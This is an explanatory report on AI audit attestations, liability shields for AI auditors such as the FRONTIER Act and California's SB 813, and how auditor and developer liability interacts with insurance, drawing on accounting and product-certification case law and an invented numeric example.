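# Liability Protection for AI Auditors and the Insurance of Audited AI Systems

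## What is an AI audit attestation, and who relies on it?

An AI audit attestation is a signed statement by an outside assessor that an AI system, or the company behind it, meets stated criteria. The idea comes from accounting, where an outside accountant signs an opinion on a company's books, and lenders and shareholders rely on it without seeing the books themselves. Some AI companies now let outsiders examine their models, and customers, regulators and insurers have begun to treat the results as evidence of safety.

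When an auditor is wrong, somebody has to bear the loss, and American lawmakers are deciding whether injured parties may sue the auditor. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar nearly all such suits against federally licensed auditors. Its sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it went to two House committees the same day. Some state proposals would protect the audited company instead. Some insurers now refuse to cover AI losses, and a few use audit results to decide which losses they will cover.

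### What the auditor examines

An AI auditor is an outside person or body that examines an AI system or its developer and reports on it. The audit may cover the trained model itself, which testers can probe to see, for example, whether it will help someone build a weapon. It may cover a product, meaning the model plus the filters, tools and software around it. Or it may cover the company, including who can overrule the safety team, how well the firm guards the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft, and what staff do with models kept for internal use.

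The fullest account of this work, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), argues that auditors of the most capable, or "frontier", systems should examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm without ever reaching a customer, and tests of released products would miss that. It found that, as of December 2025, outside assessors mostly measured what models can do. Most had the same access as an ordinary user, and few looked at governance or safety culture.

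The paper also grades audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" range from audits that depend heavily on what the company supplies to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and they count the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach even the lowest. Anyone who relies on an attestation at that level therefore also relies on the developer's candor.

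### What the signature certifies

*AT Section 101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, covers an accountant's report on a subject, or on a claim about it, "that is the responsibility of another party". The company remains responsible for its own affairs, and the accountant for the opinion. *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* describes the most thorough kind of engagement, in which the accountant seeks "reasonable assurance" that the subject is free of material misstatement and gives a written opinion on whether it meets the criteria. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence that still leaves room for error. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to affect a reader's decision.

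The opinion also needs criteria, and those for AI auditing are weak. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the field "virtually non-existent" and short of standard procedures. They were opposing a bill to regulate AI auditors, so they had a reason to exaggerate the field's weaknesses, but Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing, also describe standards as nascent.

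Lawmakers have mostly left auditors to fill the gap in safety standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, license applicants would submit their own benchmarks and methods for approval by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. California's bill originally included a state commission to write safety standards, but legislators removed it in August 2026, a change that the software trade group BSA welcomed. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants also propose their own metrics.

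The statement an auditor signs matters as much as the audit criteria. One of the two reports the FRONTIER Act would create is a yearly compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. In it, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially followed its own published safety framework, and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. Illinois's SB 315 contains a nearly identical list of report contents. This kind of audit does not show that the framework itself is good, although the federal bill would have regulators set minimum requirements for frameworks.

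For the second report, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to retain a licensed assessor, who would report at least every six months on whether the framework, the company's governance and its handling of detected risks are adequate. The partner who signs certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the assessor was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the work followed the regulations. These certifications concern only the report and the assessor, who judges the developer's safeguards later. The developer has fourteen days to describe its fixes, and the assessor then has seven days to sign an opinion on whether they will ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines that phrase as a state in which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk,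 so an assessor could properly sign a favorable opinion on a model with a real chance of causing a disaster.

California's registry law requires less. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must give the client a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law's provisions.

An attestation is not a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues also warn that its conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. The FRONTIER Act would require the assessor to file a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. The seven days start when the assessor makes that decision, not when the model changes.

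### Audit, attestation, certification, verification

People in the field use "audit", "attestation" and "certification" loosely. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party. An attestation is the signed statement that may come at the end. Testers who give the developer a private list of faults have done useful work, but they have not made an attestation. In certification, a body decides whether something meets a published standard and, if so, grants it a named status, which the body can later withdraw. Electrical goods have long carried certification marks, and AIUC-1, a standard from the AI Underwriting Company, applies the same approach to AI products.

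An independent verification organization, or IVO, is an AI auditor that a government has licensed or designated to verify that AI risks are adequately controlled. The nonprofit Fathom developed and promotes this approach. "Verification" here is broader than in Brundage and colleagues' paper, where it means checking whether a single claim is true, such as a claim about the amount of computing power used in training.

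The federal bill would require the largest developers to hire an IVO, but California requires no developer to engage one, according to GovBuddy's text. That text also shows that California designates IVOs based on demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. The state agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application rules.

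### Who pays, and who relies on what

| Party | What it pays | What it uses the attestation for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The auditor's fee, and premiums on its own insurance | Winning customers, meeting legal duties, showing in court that it took care |
| Company using the system | The developer, and premiums on its own insurance | Replacing tests it cannot run itself |
| Auditor | Premiums on its own insurance | Earning the fee and a reputation |
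| Insurer | Claims that its policies cover | Deciding whom to insure, and at what price |
| Injured outsider | Nothing | Usually nothing, since the outsider has never seen it |

The developer chooses and pays its own examiner, which is a long-standing problem in auditing. SB 813 lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same ban for the yearly compliance audit, and leaves the conflict-of-interest and funding rules for IVOs to later regulation. Even with such a ban, an examiner that wants to be hired again the next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. The warning is relevant to AI auditing because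 only a few companies build frontier models.

The people who rely on the attestation also see less than the auditor saw. Under the federal bill, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, with redactions allowed for trade secrets, security and other reasons. The Under Secretary would get the full report. A hospital choosing a model, or an insurer pricing coverage for one, would see only the public version unless it could negotiate for more.

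Some of the attestation's value to insurers is still only hoped for. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give insurers the standardized risk data they lack and allow them to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that happening.

Unlike the other parties, an injured outsider depends on the auditor's work without having hired the auditor or chosen the model. An example is a patient who dies after criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers.

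### An invented case

This example and its figures are invented. An auditor charges a developer $4 million to examine its system and spends $3 million on the work. The auditor has $10 million in assets and $20 million of insurance against claims for faulty work. The developer has a $50 million liability policy. A certain fault, if the auditor misses it, may cause outsiders a $1 billion loss. The yearly chance of that loss is 2% if the auditor does no work and 0.1% if it does the $3 million of work.

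A 2% chance of losing $1 billion is an average loss of $20 million a year. At 0.1%, the average is $1 million. So $3 million of work reduces the average loss by $19 million, a net gain of $16 million for everyone combined, and leaves the auditor $1 million of its fee. Real auditors don't have probabilities nearly this precise.

If the $1 billion loss happens, the auditor and its insurer can pay $30 million between them, and the developer's policy adds $50 million. Together they cover 8 cents of each dollar of harm. The developer has to pay the other $920 million from its own funds, and the people who were hurt bear whatever it can't pay. Lawyers call a defendant with too little money to pay the damages judgment-proof, and the auditor very nearly is for a loss this size. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts above $1 billion of property damage, or above 50 people killed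 or seriously injured, in a single incident. This example assumes the loss is all property damage and one dollar over the threshold, so it meets that part of the definition.

### The insurance words

A premium is the price of a policy. The insurer sets it by adding its costs and a margin to the average payout it expects. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, however large the harm, and for the developer here it is $50 million. Liability insurance pays when the policyholder is legally responsible for someone else's loss. The auditor's $20 million of cover is a type of liability insurance called professional indemnity insurance, or errors and omissions insurance in the United States. It pays when a client or anyone else successfully sues a professional for faulty work.

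An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. If the developer's policy excludes harm caused by AI, its $50 million of coverage pays nothing in the invented case. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers, in which another company takes on part of the possible losses in return for part of the premiums. Most insurers depend on it for very large risks, and an insurer whose reinsurer refuses AI losses will usually have to lower its limits or add its own exclusion.

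Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier buyers to seek more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose two developers each want a $50 million limit against the hypothetical loss, and one has a 2% yearly chance of suffering it while the other has a 0.1% chance. The insurer should expect to pay out $1 million a year on the first and $50,000 on the second. If it cannot tell them apart, it might charge both $525,000. The safer developer would then be paying more than ten times its expected claims and may well go without insurance, leaving the insurer to cover the riskier one for about half its expected claims. An attestation would solve this if it reliably separated the two developers, but not if both could get it.

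Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. In insurance it arises after the policy is sold, which is why policies often make the policyholder pay the first part of any claim. A law that shifts the loss to someone else can have the same effect.

### Two shields

A liability shield is any legal rule that removes a claim for damages, caps it, or makes it harder to win. Auditor immunity is a shield that bars lawsuits against an auditor for harm caused by a system it assessed, but leaves injured people free to sue the developer. The FRONTIER Act gives licensed IVOs this immunity, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

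Under a developer presumption, the law presumes that a company whose system passed verification is not liable unless the injured person proves certain facts, but the auditor may still be sued. Some proposals have gone beyond a presumption. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that California's SB 813 began as a bill to give "civil immunity" for harms caused by AI that a private, state-designated body had certified. The enacted version has no such immunity and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

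Proposals about IVOs include both auditor immunity and a presumption that protects developers. The two are easy to confuse, but they block recovery of very different sums. In the hypothetical case, the injured lose at most $30 million to auditor immunity. If they could not overcome the developer's presumption, they would lose access to the developer's own funds and its $50 million policy, because a liability insurer owes them nothing when its policyholder is not liable. A legislature could also pass both protections, which would leave the injured to bear the whole $1 billion loss.

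## What would an AI auditor owe to people harmed by a system it approved?

Without a liability shield, what an AI auditor owes depends mostly on who is suing and what kind of harm they suffered. An auditor owes its client careful work. In most American states it owes far less to a stranger who loses money, even one who read its report. A stranger who is physically injured has a better chance of winning, though the precedents are few and old. No court appears to have ruled on an AI auditor's liability, so the best guide is a handful of cases about accountants, a product-testing laboratory, a magazine and a certifier of breast implants.

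### The client's claim

A developer can sue the auditor it hired for breach of contract or careless work, but neither claim makes the auditor a guarantor. *Accountants' Legal Responsibility* (Levy, 1954) quotes an older treatise under which a professional undertakes "for good faith and integrity, but not for infallibility". An auditor that ran competent tests and still missed a dangerous behavior would owe the developer nothing. If it skipped tests it had promised to run, it would owe the developer compensation for the resulting losses, up to any limit in the contract.

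Audit and testing contracts usually cap what the auditor will pay the client, often at the fee or a multiple of it. With a cap equal to the $4 million fee in the invented case, a developer that lost $50 million because of a bad audit would recover $4 million. The contract may also exclude whole kinds of loss, such as lost sales. Courts generally won't let a cap protect an auditor from its own fraud, and some won't let it cover gross negligence either.

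Many contracts add an indemnity, in which the client promises to reimburse the auditor if someone else sues over the work. It is hard to know how often AI auditors get these terms. Brundage and colleagues found that developers give assessors access through custom contracts that the public rarely sees.

None of these clauses binds people outside the contract, because a contract limits only the rights of those who agreed to it. A liability cap therefore doesn't limit what an injured hospital patient can claim. An indemnity doesn't reduce the claim either, though it lets the auditor recover the money from the developer if the developer can still pay. But the contract also gives the patient no rights, so the patient must show that the law itself required the auditor to take care on the patient's behalf. Lawyers call this a duty of care, and most of the cases depend on whether one exists.

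### Strangers who lose money

In 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet that stated a net worth of about $1.07 million for Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that was in fact insolvent. An employee had added $706,843 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and a jury could conclude that the auditors never checked the entry against the other books. A lender called Ultramares relied on the certificate, made a series of loans, and lost money when Stern collapsed. The jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for negligence.

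In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* (1931), the New York Court of Appeals threw that award out, although the judges agreed the evidence supported a finding of carelessness. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that accountants who owed care to every reader would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The firm had supplied 32 numbered copies of the certificate and knew Stern would show them to lenders, but nobody had mentioned Ultramares. Cardozo contrasted Ultramares with an earlier case in which a seller of beans asked public weighers to certify a weight for a particular buyer. The weighers were liable to that buyer because the purpose of their job was to inform the buyer.

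Cardozo left fraud claims open and defined fraud broadly. An auditor commits fraud by certifying as fact something it doesn't know, or by doing work so poor that it can't have believed its own opinion. The court ordered a new trial on the fraud claim. An AI auditor that certified tests it never ran would be exposed to fraud claims, even from people who were not its clients.

New York later spelled out when someone other than the client may sue an accountant for negligence. The accountant must have known that the report would serve a particular purpose and who would rely on it for that purpose. The accountant must also have done something that linked it to that person or firm and showed it understood that they would rely on the report.

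Most other states have followed a somewhat wider rule, section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of American common law, and it binds nobody until a court adopts it. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information to guide others in business is liable for the financial losses of a limited group. The supplier must intend to guide that group, or know that its client does, and the loss must come from the transaction the supplier had in mind or a very similar one. If a client tells its auditor that it needs the report to get a $50,000 loan, the auditor may be liable to the lender even if it never learns the lender's name. But an auditor that does a routine annual audit for no stated purpose is not liable to a bank that relies on the report to make a loan, even if the auditor knows that banks commonly use such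 reports.

The California Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). Osborne Computer, which made an early portable computer, went bankrupt in 1983, months after Arthur Young gave a clean opinion on accounts showing a profit of $69,000. The investors' expert said the company had actually lost more than $3 million and listed over 40 faults in the audit. A jury cleared Arthur Young of fraud and of negligent misrepresentation (making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it) but awarded the investors about $4.3 million for ordinary negligence.

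The California Supreme Court reversed that award 5–2. It held that only the client may sue over careless audit work. However, people in the section 552 group may sue for negligent misrepresentation in the report, and anyone the auditor could reasonably expect to be affected may sue for intentional fraud.

The majority gave three reasons. First, the client prepares the accounts and controls who sees the report, so an auditor liable to every reader would pay damages far out of proportion to its fault. Second, lenders and investors can protect themselves by commissioning their own audit or negotiating better terms. Third, the judges doubted that wider liability would improve audits much, and thought it might make them scarcer and more expensive.

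The argument about blame applies at least as well to AI, since today's AI auditors depend heavily on what developers show them. The argument about self-protection applies to banks and insurers, but not to a patient who has never heard of the auditor.

A few courts went further than California. New Jersey's high court held in 1983 that an auditor owes a duty of care to everyone it should expect the company to give the accounts to for proper business purposes. By the California court's 1992 count, which may be out of date, only Wisconsin and Mississippi had also endorsed a foreseeability rule. That court counted at least nine states that followed something close to New York's rule and at least 17 state and federal decisions that had endorsed section 552.

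Section 11 of the federal Securities Act of 1933 also allows investors who buy newly registered shares to sue an accountant, or "any person whose profession gives authority to a statement made by him", over a false or misleading report in the registration documents. The company must have named that person with their consent, and the person can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. If an AI developer quoted a named auditor's safety report when selling shares, Section 11 might cover the auditor.

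### Strangers who suffer physical harm

Courts have been much more willing to find a duty when someone is physically injured. In an opinion reprinted in Harvard's *B. Economic Harm*, a set of readings for law students, the court applies ordinary negligence principles when a professional's carelessness physically injures a third party, but not when it causes only financial loss.

In the most relevant case, a fire extinguisher exploded and injured Allen Hempstead in January 1963 while he was helping to put out a fire at the Virginia apartment complex where he worked. Underwriters' Laboratories, a nonprofit testing organization, had listed the extinguisher as meeting its standards and let the manufacturer attach a label with the laboratory's name and the word "Inspected". Hempstead sued the manufacturer and the laboratory. The laboratory asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that it had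 neither made nor sold the extinguisher and had no dealings with him.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967) refused. The judge found no earlier decision on the liability of a testing company and turned to section 324A of the Restatement. That section applies to anyone who provides a service, paid or free, that they should recognize as necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. They are liable for physical harm that results from their carelessness if one of three conditions holds:

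- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- they had taken over a duty that their client owed to the third person
- the harm happened because the client or the third person relied on the service

The judge relied on the condition about increased risk. He also thought the listing had helped sell the extinguisher, since the local fire code let officials accept equipment based on its listing. Laws that require or reward AI audits would give an attestation a similar role.

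The ruling is a weak precedent, though, because the judge was predicting what Virginia's courts would do and assumed for the sake of argument that the laboratory had been careless. The laboratory argued that the manufacturer had departed from the approved design. The judge also compared the risk Hempstead faced with the risk after a careful test. Other courts have instead asked whether the defendant left people worse off than if it had done nothing, which is much harder to prove. By that standard, if a developer would have released its model without any audit, a careless audit may not have added to the danger. An injured person would then need to show reliance, for example that a hospital bought the model because of the attestation, or that the developer cut its own testing because it trusted the auditor's.

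Two years later a California court allowed a similar claim over a pair of shoes. A woman who bought them in 1966 slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor while wearing them and was severely injured. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine, whose publisher, Hearst, told readers it satisfied itself that advertised products were "good ones". She said she had relied on the seal, and that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

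The California Court of Appeal's *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969) held that a company that endorses products for its own profit must use ordinary care. Hearst's seal promised only a refund or replacement, but that did not limit its liability for an injury. The court refused to hold Hearst liable without fault, so an endorser that examines samples isn't responsible for a single pair of shoes with a manufacturing defect. The court decided only whether the suit could go ahead, not whether Hearst had been careless.

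The judges cited section 311 of the Restatement, which makes someone who carelessly gives false information liable for physical harm that results when another person reasonably acts on it. The victim can be a third person whom the speaker should expect that action to endanger, so an injured patient might not need to have read the attestation if the hospital relied on it.

Later California cases kept *Hanberry* narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal dismissed a claim against a magazine over a product it had only advertised, and called *Hanberry* the only reported California decision of its kind. In a 2021 case, a shopper complained that the maker of her chicken had a misleading certificate of humane treatment. According to the law firm Severson, she could not use *Hanberry* because she had no physical injury, and would have had to fit within the narrow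 group that section 552 protects.

### The breast implant cases

European courts have considered a certifier's liability in a much larger case. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone until French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell the implants across the European Union. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

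Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. On a referral from the German courts, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2017 that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. But if it has evidence that a product may break the rules, it must take all the steps needed to do its job. The court also held that the certifier's role is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when a careless certifier must compensate them.

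Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. But in France, the highest civil court overturned a judgment in TÜV Rheinland's favor in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

An AI auditor that relies on documents and demonstrations from the developer resembles a certifier that announces its visits. The Schmitt ruling, which does not bind American courts, suggests that such an audit may be acceptable until a warning sign appears, such as test results that don't match the developer's account. The auditor would then have to investigate.

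### Three invented plaintiffs

Suppose a payroll company buys an AI agent after reading a favorable audit summary on the developer's website. The agent sends wages to the wrong accounts and the company loses $6 million. Separately, an insurer sells the developer a $50 million liability policy after the auditor sends it the full report and discusses the results with its staff. The report is wrong, and the insurer pays out on a risk it would have refused. If both sue the auditor for negligence, the likely answers are:

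| Rule on financial loss | Payroll company | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| New York's linking test | No | Probably yes |
| Section 552, as in California | Probably not | Yes, if its reliance was reasonable |
| New Jersey's 1983 rule | Probably yes | Probably yes |

The payroll company is in the same position as the bank that lends on a routine annual audit. It would have a stronger claim against the auditor if the developer had said the report was needed to win the payroll company's contract. A less familiar part of section 552 could also help, since it can make someone with a public duty to supply information liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. If a statute requires auditors to publish their findings for the benefit of customers, the payroll company could argue that it belongs to that group. Whether an AI audit law creates such a duty would depend on its wording. Either way, the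 company could still sue the developer under their contract, subject to any liability cap in it.

If the agent had wiped the company's files instead, the company might argue that the loss was physical damage to property, which section 324A covers. Courts disagree about whether data is physical property.

The insurer would have trouble proving that it reasonably relied on the report. Audit conclusions become outdated quickly, so an insurer that used a six-month-old report for a model that had since changed would have a weak case. A court following *Bily* would also ask why such a sophisticated buyer had not negotiated its own protection. In *Industrial Indemnity Co. v. Touche Ross & Co* (1993), the California Court of Appeal applied *Bily* to an insurance company's suit against an auditor, so insurers get no special treatment. One common solution in accounting is a letter in which the auditor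 agrees that a named outsider may rely on the report. The letter usually caps the auditor's liability, and the cap binds the outsider because the outsider has agreed to it. Insurers that pay a claim may also be able to sue in their policyholder's place, through subrogation.

The third plaintiff is the family of a patient who died after criminals used the audited model to shut down a hospital's computers. Because the harm is physical, the limits in *Ultramares* and *Bily* do not apply. The family could use section 311 if the hospital had bought the model because of the attestation. If the hospital had no connection to the model, section 324A would be the more natural basis. The family would argue that the auditor's job was to protect the public from this kind of misuse.

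It is harder to decide whether the auditor's mistake caused the death. Criminals chose to attack, and they might have used another company's model if this one had refused to help. Courts often hold that a careless party did not legally cause the harm from someone else's deliberate crime, unless that crime was the very danger the party should have guarded against. That exception seems to apply to an audit of how useful a model is to hackers.

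A guidebook case shows how such a claim can fail. A guest was shot dead at a motel listed in an Automobile Club guidebook, and his family sued the club for not inspecting the motel properly or warning him about crime in the area. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989), the California Court of Appeal ruled for the club, which had made no positive statement about the motel's security. An AI auditor that signs an opinion on the risk of cyberattacks has made a positive statement about that risk. If its attestation covered only whether the developer followed its own procedures, people harmed by the system would have a much weaker basis for a claim.

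Even a plaintiff who establishes a duty must prove that the auditor fell below the standard of a competent professional, which is hard while AI auditing has so few settled standards. Accountants have detailed rules for audits, and Underwriters' Laboratories had its own published requirements. Levy warned accountants in 1954 that if they did not set their own standards, others would impose them. In an early AI case, a jury could have to set the standard while expert witnesses disagree about which tests a careful auditor would have run.

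## Why would a legislature protect auditors from lawsuits?

An auditor that expects a jury to invent the standard of care after a disaster may turn down the job. Supporters of legal protection also argue that the possible loss far exceeds the fee, that the auditor does a job for the state, and that an auditor who fears lawsuits may hold back bad news. All four arguments have precedents in older fields. They better justify protecting auditors from the companies they examine than from injured outsiders, but the FRONTIER Act would mainly block outsiders' claims.

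### The loss and the fee

In the invented case, the auditor keeps $1 million of its $4 million fee. After its work, a 0.1% chance of a $1 billion loss remains, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. Covering every such loss would use up the auditor's whole margin, so it would need a $5 million fee to earn the same profit.

In practice the auditor could pay at most $30 million, and 0.1% of that is $30,000 a year. The owners would still lose the whole firm in a disaster, so they have reason to worry, but the average cost is small. A big accounting firm with billions to lose would face close to the full $1 million a year. This argument is therefore strongest for the firms that could best compensate victims.

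Courts have given weight to the gap between an inspector's fee and the loss it is sued over. In 1984 the cruise ship *Sundancer* hit a rock off British Columbia and sank, soon after the American Bureau of Shipping had approved it. The bureau is a classification society, a private body that inspects ships and certifies those that meet technical rules. The bureau had charged $85,000, and the shipowner sued it for $264 million. The federal appeals court in New York ruled for the bureau in 1993, treating the difference between the two sums as strong evidence that the parties had never meant the bureau to bear such a loss.

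That reasoning works only against a client, who agreed to the fee, and not against an injured patient.

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI auditors usually have far less money than developers or insurers and could face liability out of proportion to both their fees and their contribution to the harm. Auditors might then sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an outside check is most useful. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that examine AI systems. One works for UL Solutions, which grew out of Underwriters' Laboratories, the defendant in the fire extinguisher case.

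Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) had already raised the same worry in Japan. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, they imagined an auditor giving a clean opinion on the safety of a self-driving car's AI, which then causes an accident. They pointed out that a careful audit can still reach the wrong answer, and that very few people would do the work if the responsibility were too heavy. They proposed that policymakers consider either a liability exemption or an insurance system. Three of the six authors worked for Deloitte's Japanese firm, which sells audits.

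The best objection to this arithmetic is that it counts losses the auditor wouldn't owe. The 0.1% is the risk that remains after the auditor does its job properly, and negligence law doesn't make a careful auditor pay for that. The auditor would pay only if a court mistook careful work for careless work. If courts made that mistake after one disaster in four, the average cost would fall from $1 million a year to $250,000, or to $7,500 for an auditor that can pay only $30 million. The auditor would also have to pay legal fees, even in cases it won.

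A higher fee could also cover some of the risk. Only the largest developers would have to hire an IVO, and an extra $1 million is less than 0.02% of their revenue. But a fee can cover a risk only if someone can estimate it, and nobody has the data to tell whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 1%. At 1%, the average loss would be $10 million a year, two and a half times the fee.

Supporters can also say that immunity costs victims little, because the auditor's $30 million would cover only 3 cents of each dollar of harm. That is true if the developer can pay the rest. If the developer goes bankrupt and leaves only its $50 million policy, immunity removes $30 million of the $80 million available to victims, more than a third.

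### No settled standard

The objection about careful auditors holds only if courts can recognize careful work. Courts have sometimes refused to hear negligence claims because they had no way to judge whether the work was careful. In 1976 the California Court of Appeal rejected a suit by a young man who blamed negligent teaching for his fifth-grade reading level when he graduated from a San Francisco high school. The judges found that classroom methods offered "no readily acceptable standards of care" and declined to make schools liable.

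AI auditing has a similar problem. Ema and colleagues write that AI audits are hard partly because performance standards are difficult to set.

However, courts have also set standards for industries that had none. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios, which most tug operators did not supply at the time. In 1932 a federal appeals court still held the tugs' owner responsible. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires. A jury in an AI case could conclude that a competent auditor would have run a cheap and obvious test, even if few auditors did so.

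The FRONTIER Act would also largely remove the problem of missing standards for the auditors it protects. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs. Licensed auditors would therefore have written rules and government-approved methods to follow. Unlicensed auditors would have neither, and the bill gives them no immunity. The immunity clause also has no expiry date, although the lack of standards is temporary.

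Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower protection, a "safe harbor" for auditors who follow established best practices. If someone sued, a court could check whether the auditor had followed them. This would reward careful work, but someone would first have to write down the best practices. They suggest that a new oversight body modeled on the PCAOB could do this.

### Private firms doing the state's work

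People harmed by a bad U.S. government inspection can rarely sue the government. In 1973 a fire on a Boeing 707 near Paris killed most of the people aboard. Victims' families and the airline, Varig, blamed the Federal Aviation Administration for approving an aircraft type with an unsafe lavatory trash compartment. The Supreme Court barred the claims in 1984 because federal law protects an agency's policy choices, including the FAA's choice to rely on spot checks.

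If the Commerce Department tested AI models itself, injured people would probably face the same obstacle to suing it. So a legislature could reasonably ask why a private firm should be easier to sue for doing the same work.

IVOs would have some duties that look governmental. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

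Shipping is the closest precedent, because many countries let classification societies inspect ships and issue safety certificates on the government's behalf. In the *Sundancer* case, the court held that the American Bureau of Shipping was immune under Bahamian law for the certificates it had issued for the Bahamas.

In 1995, Britain's highest court protected a Japanese classification society from a lawsuit by cargo owners, without relying on state immunity. The society's surveyor had let a ship with a cracked hull continue its voyage after temporary repairs, and it sank with cargo worth about $6 million. The majority reasoned that classification societies work for the collective welfare, and worried that liability would make them reluctant to survey the ships that most needed it. Brundage and colleagues have a similar worry about audits of the riskiest AI systems.

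The European Union's top court was less willing to accept that a certifier shares the state's protection. In 2006 the Panamanian-flagged ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio '98* sank in the Red Sea, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and victims' relatives sued the ship's certifier, Rina, in its home city of Genoa. Rina argued that it had acted for Panama and therefore shared Panama's immunity from foreign courts.

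The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that a certifier doesn't get that immunity just because it acts for a state. It must have used public powers, which private parties don't have. Rina was paid under a commercial contract with the shipowner and checked the ship against requirements that others had set. The ruling allowed the Italian court to hear the case but did not decide whether Rina had been careless.

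An IVO would be in much the same position as Rina. The developer would hire it under a contract, and only the Secretary could suspend a model. IVOs would have more say than Rina over the criteria, though only with the Under Secretary's approval. The EU ruling weakens the claim that an IVO deserves immunity because it is really part of the government, though Congress could still grant immunity by statute. Unlike a federal inspector, an IVO would depend on the company it inspects for next year's contract.

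### Fear of reporting bad news

Hospitals rely on doctors to review one another's work, and a doctor who loses the right to practice at a hospital may sue the reviewers. In Astoria, Oregon, a surgeon turned down a partnership in the local clinic and opened a competing practice. Clinic doctors later took part in hospital review proceedings against him. He sued them under antitrust law, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the law automatically tripled.

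Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act in 1986, while that case was still in the courts, declaring that the threat of damages "unreasonably discourages" doctors from taking part in peer review. The Act protects reviewers from damages if they reasonably believe they are improving care, make a reasonable effort to get the facts, give the doctor under review notice and a fair hearing, and reasonably believe that the facts justify their decision. Courts presume that the reviewers met these conditions unless the doctor proves otherwise. A hospital that fails to report serious disciplinary actions to the federal government can lose the protection for three years.

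Supporters of auditor immunity can fairly say that AI auditors, like medical reviewers, need freedom to deliver bad news. That is a reason to protect them from developers, whose lawsuits over harsh reports would push auditors to soften later ones. Immunity from injured patients' claims is harder to justify this way, because lawsuits over lenient reports would push auditors to be tougher. The 1986 Act makes a similar distinction. It protects reviewers from the doctor they reviewed but preserves patients' rights to sue over negligent treatment.

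Victims' lawsuits could still discourage frankness, because an auditor that records a doubt and then signs a favorable opinion has created evidence against itself. Its lawyers might therefore tell the staff to write less down. This drawback seems smaller than the pressure a paying client can apply.

As an example of legal risk, Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who fears that a client will sue over honest findings that damaged its products or share price. The FRONTIER Act could produce much larger claims of this kind. If an IVO warned the Secretary of an imminent catastrophe, a first emergency order could suspend the model for up to 45 days. For a developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue, all from that model, a 45-day suspension would cost about $600 million.

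If the warning turned out to be mistaken, the developer might sue the IVO. The bill's immunity probably wouldn't help, because it covers losses connected with "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and no catastrophe would have happened. The IVO would have to rely on its contract and on the protection that courts often give to good-faith reports to the authorities. So the bill may leave auditors open to lawsuits in the situation where the argument about frankness is most convincing.

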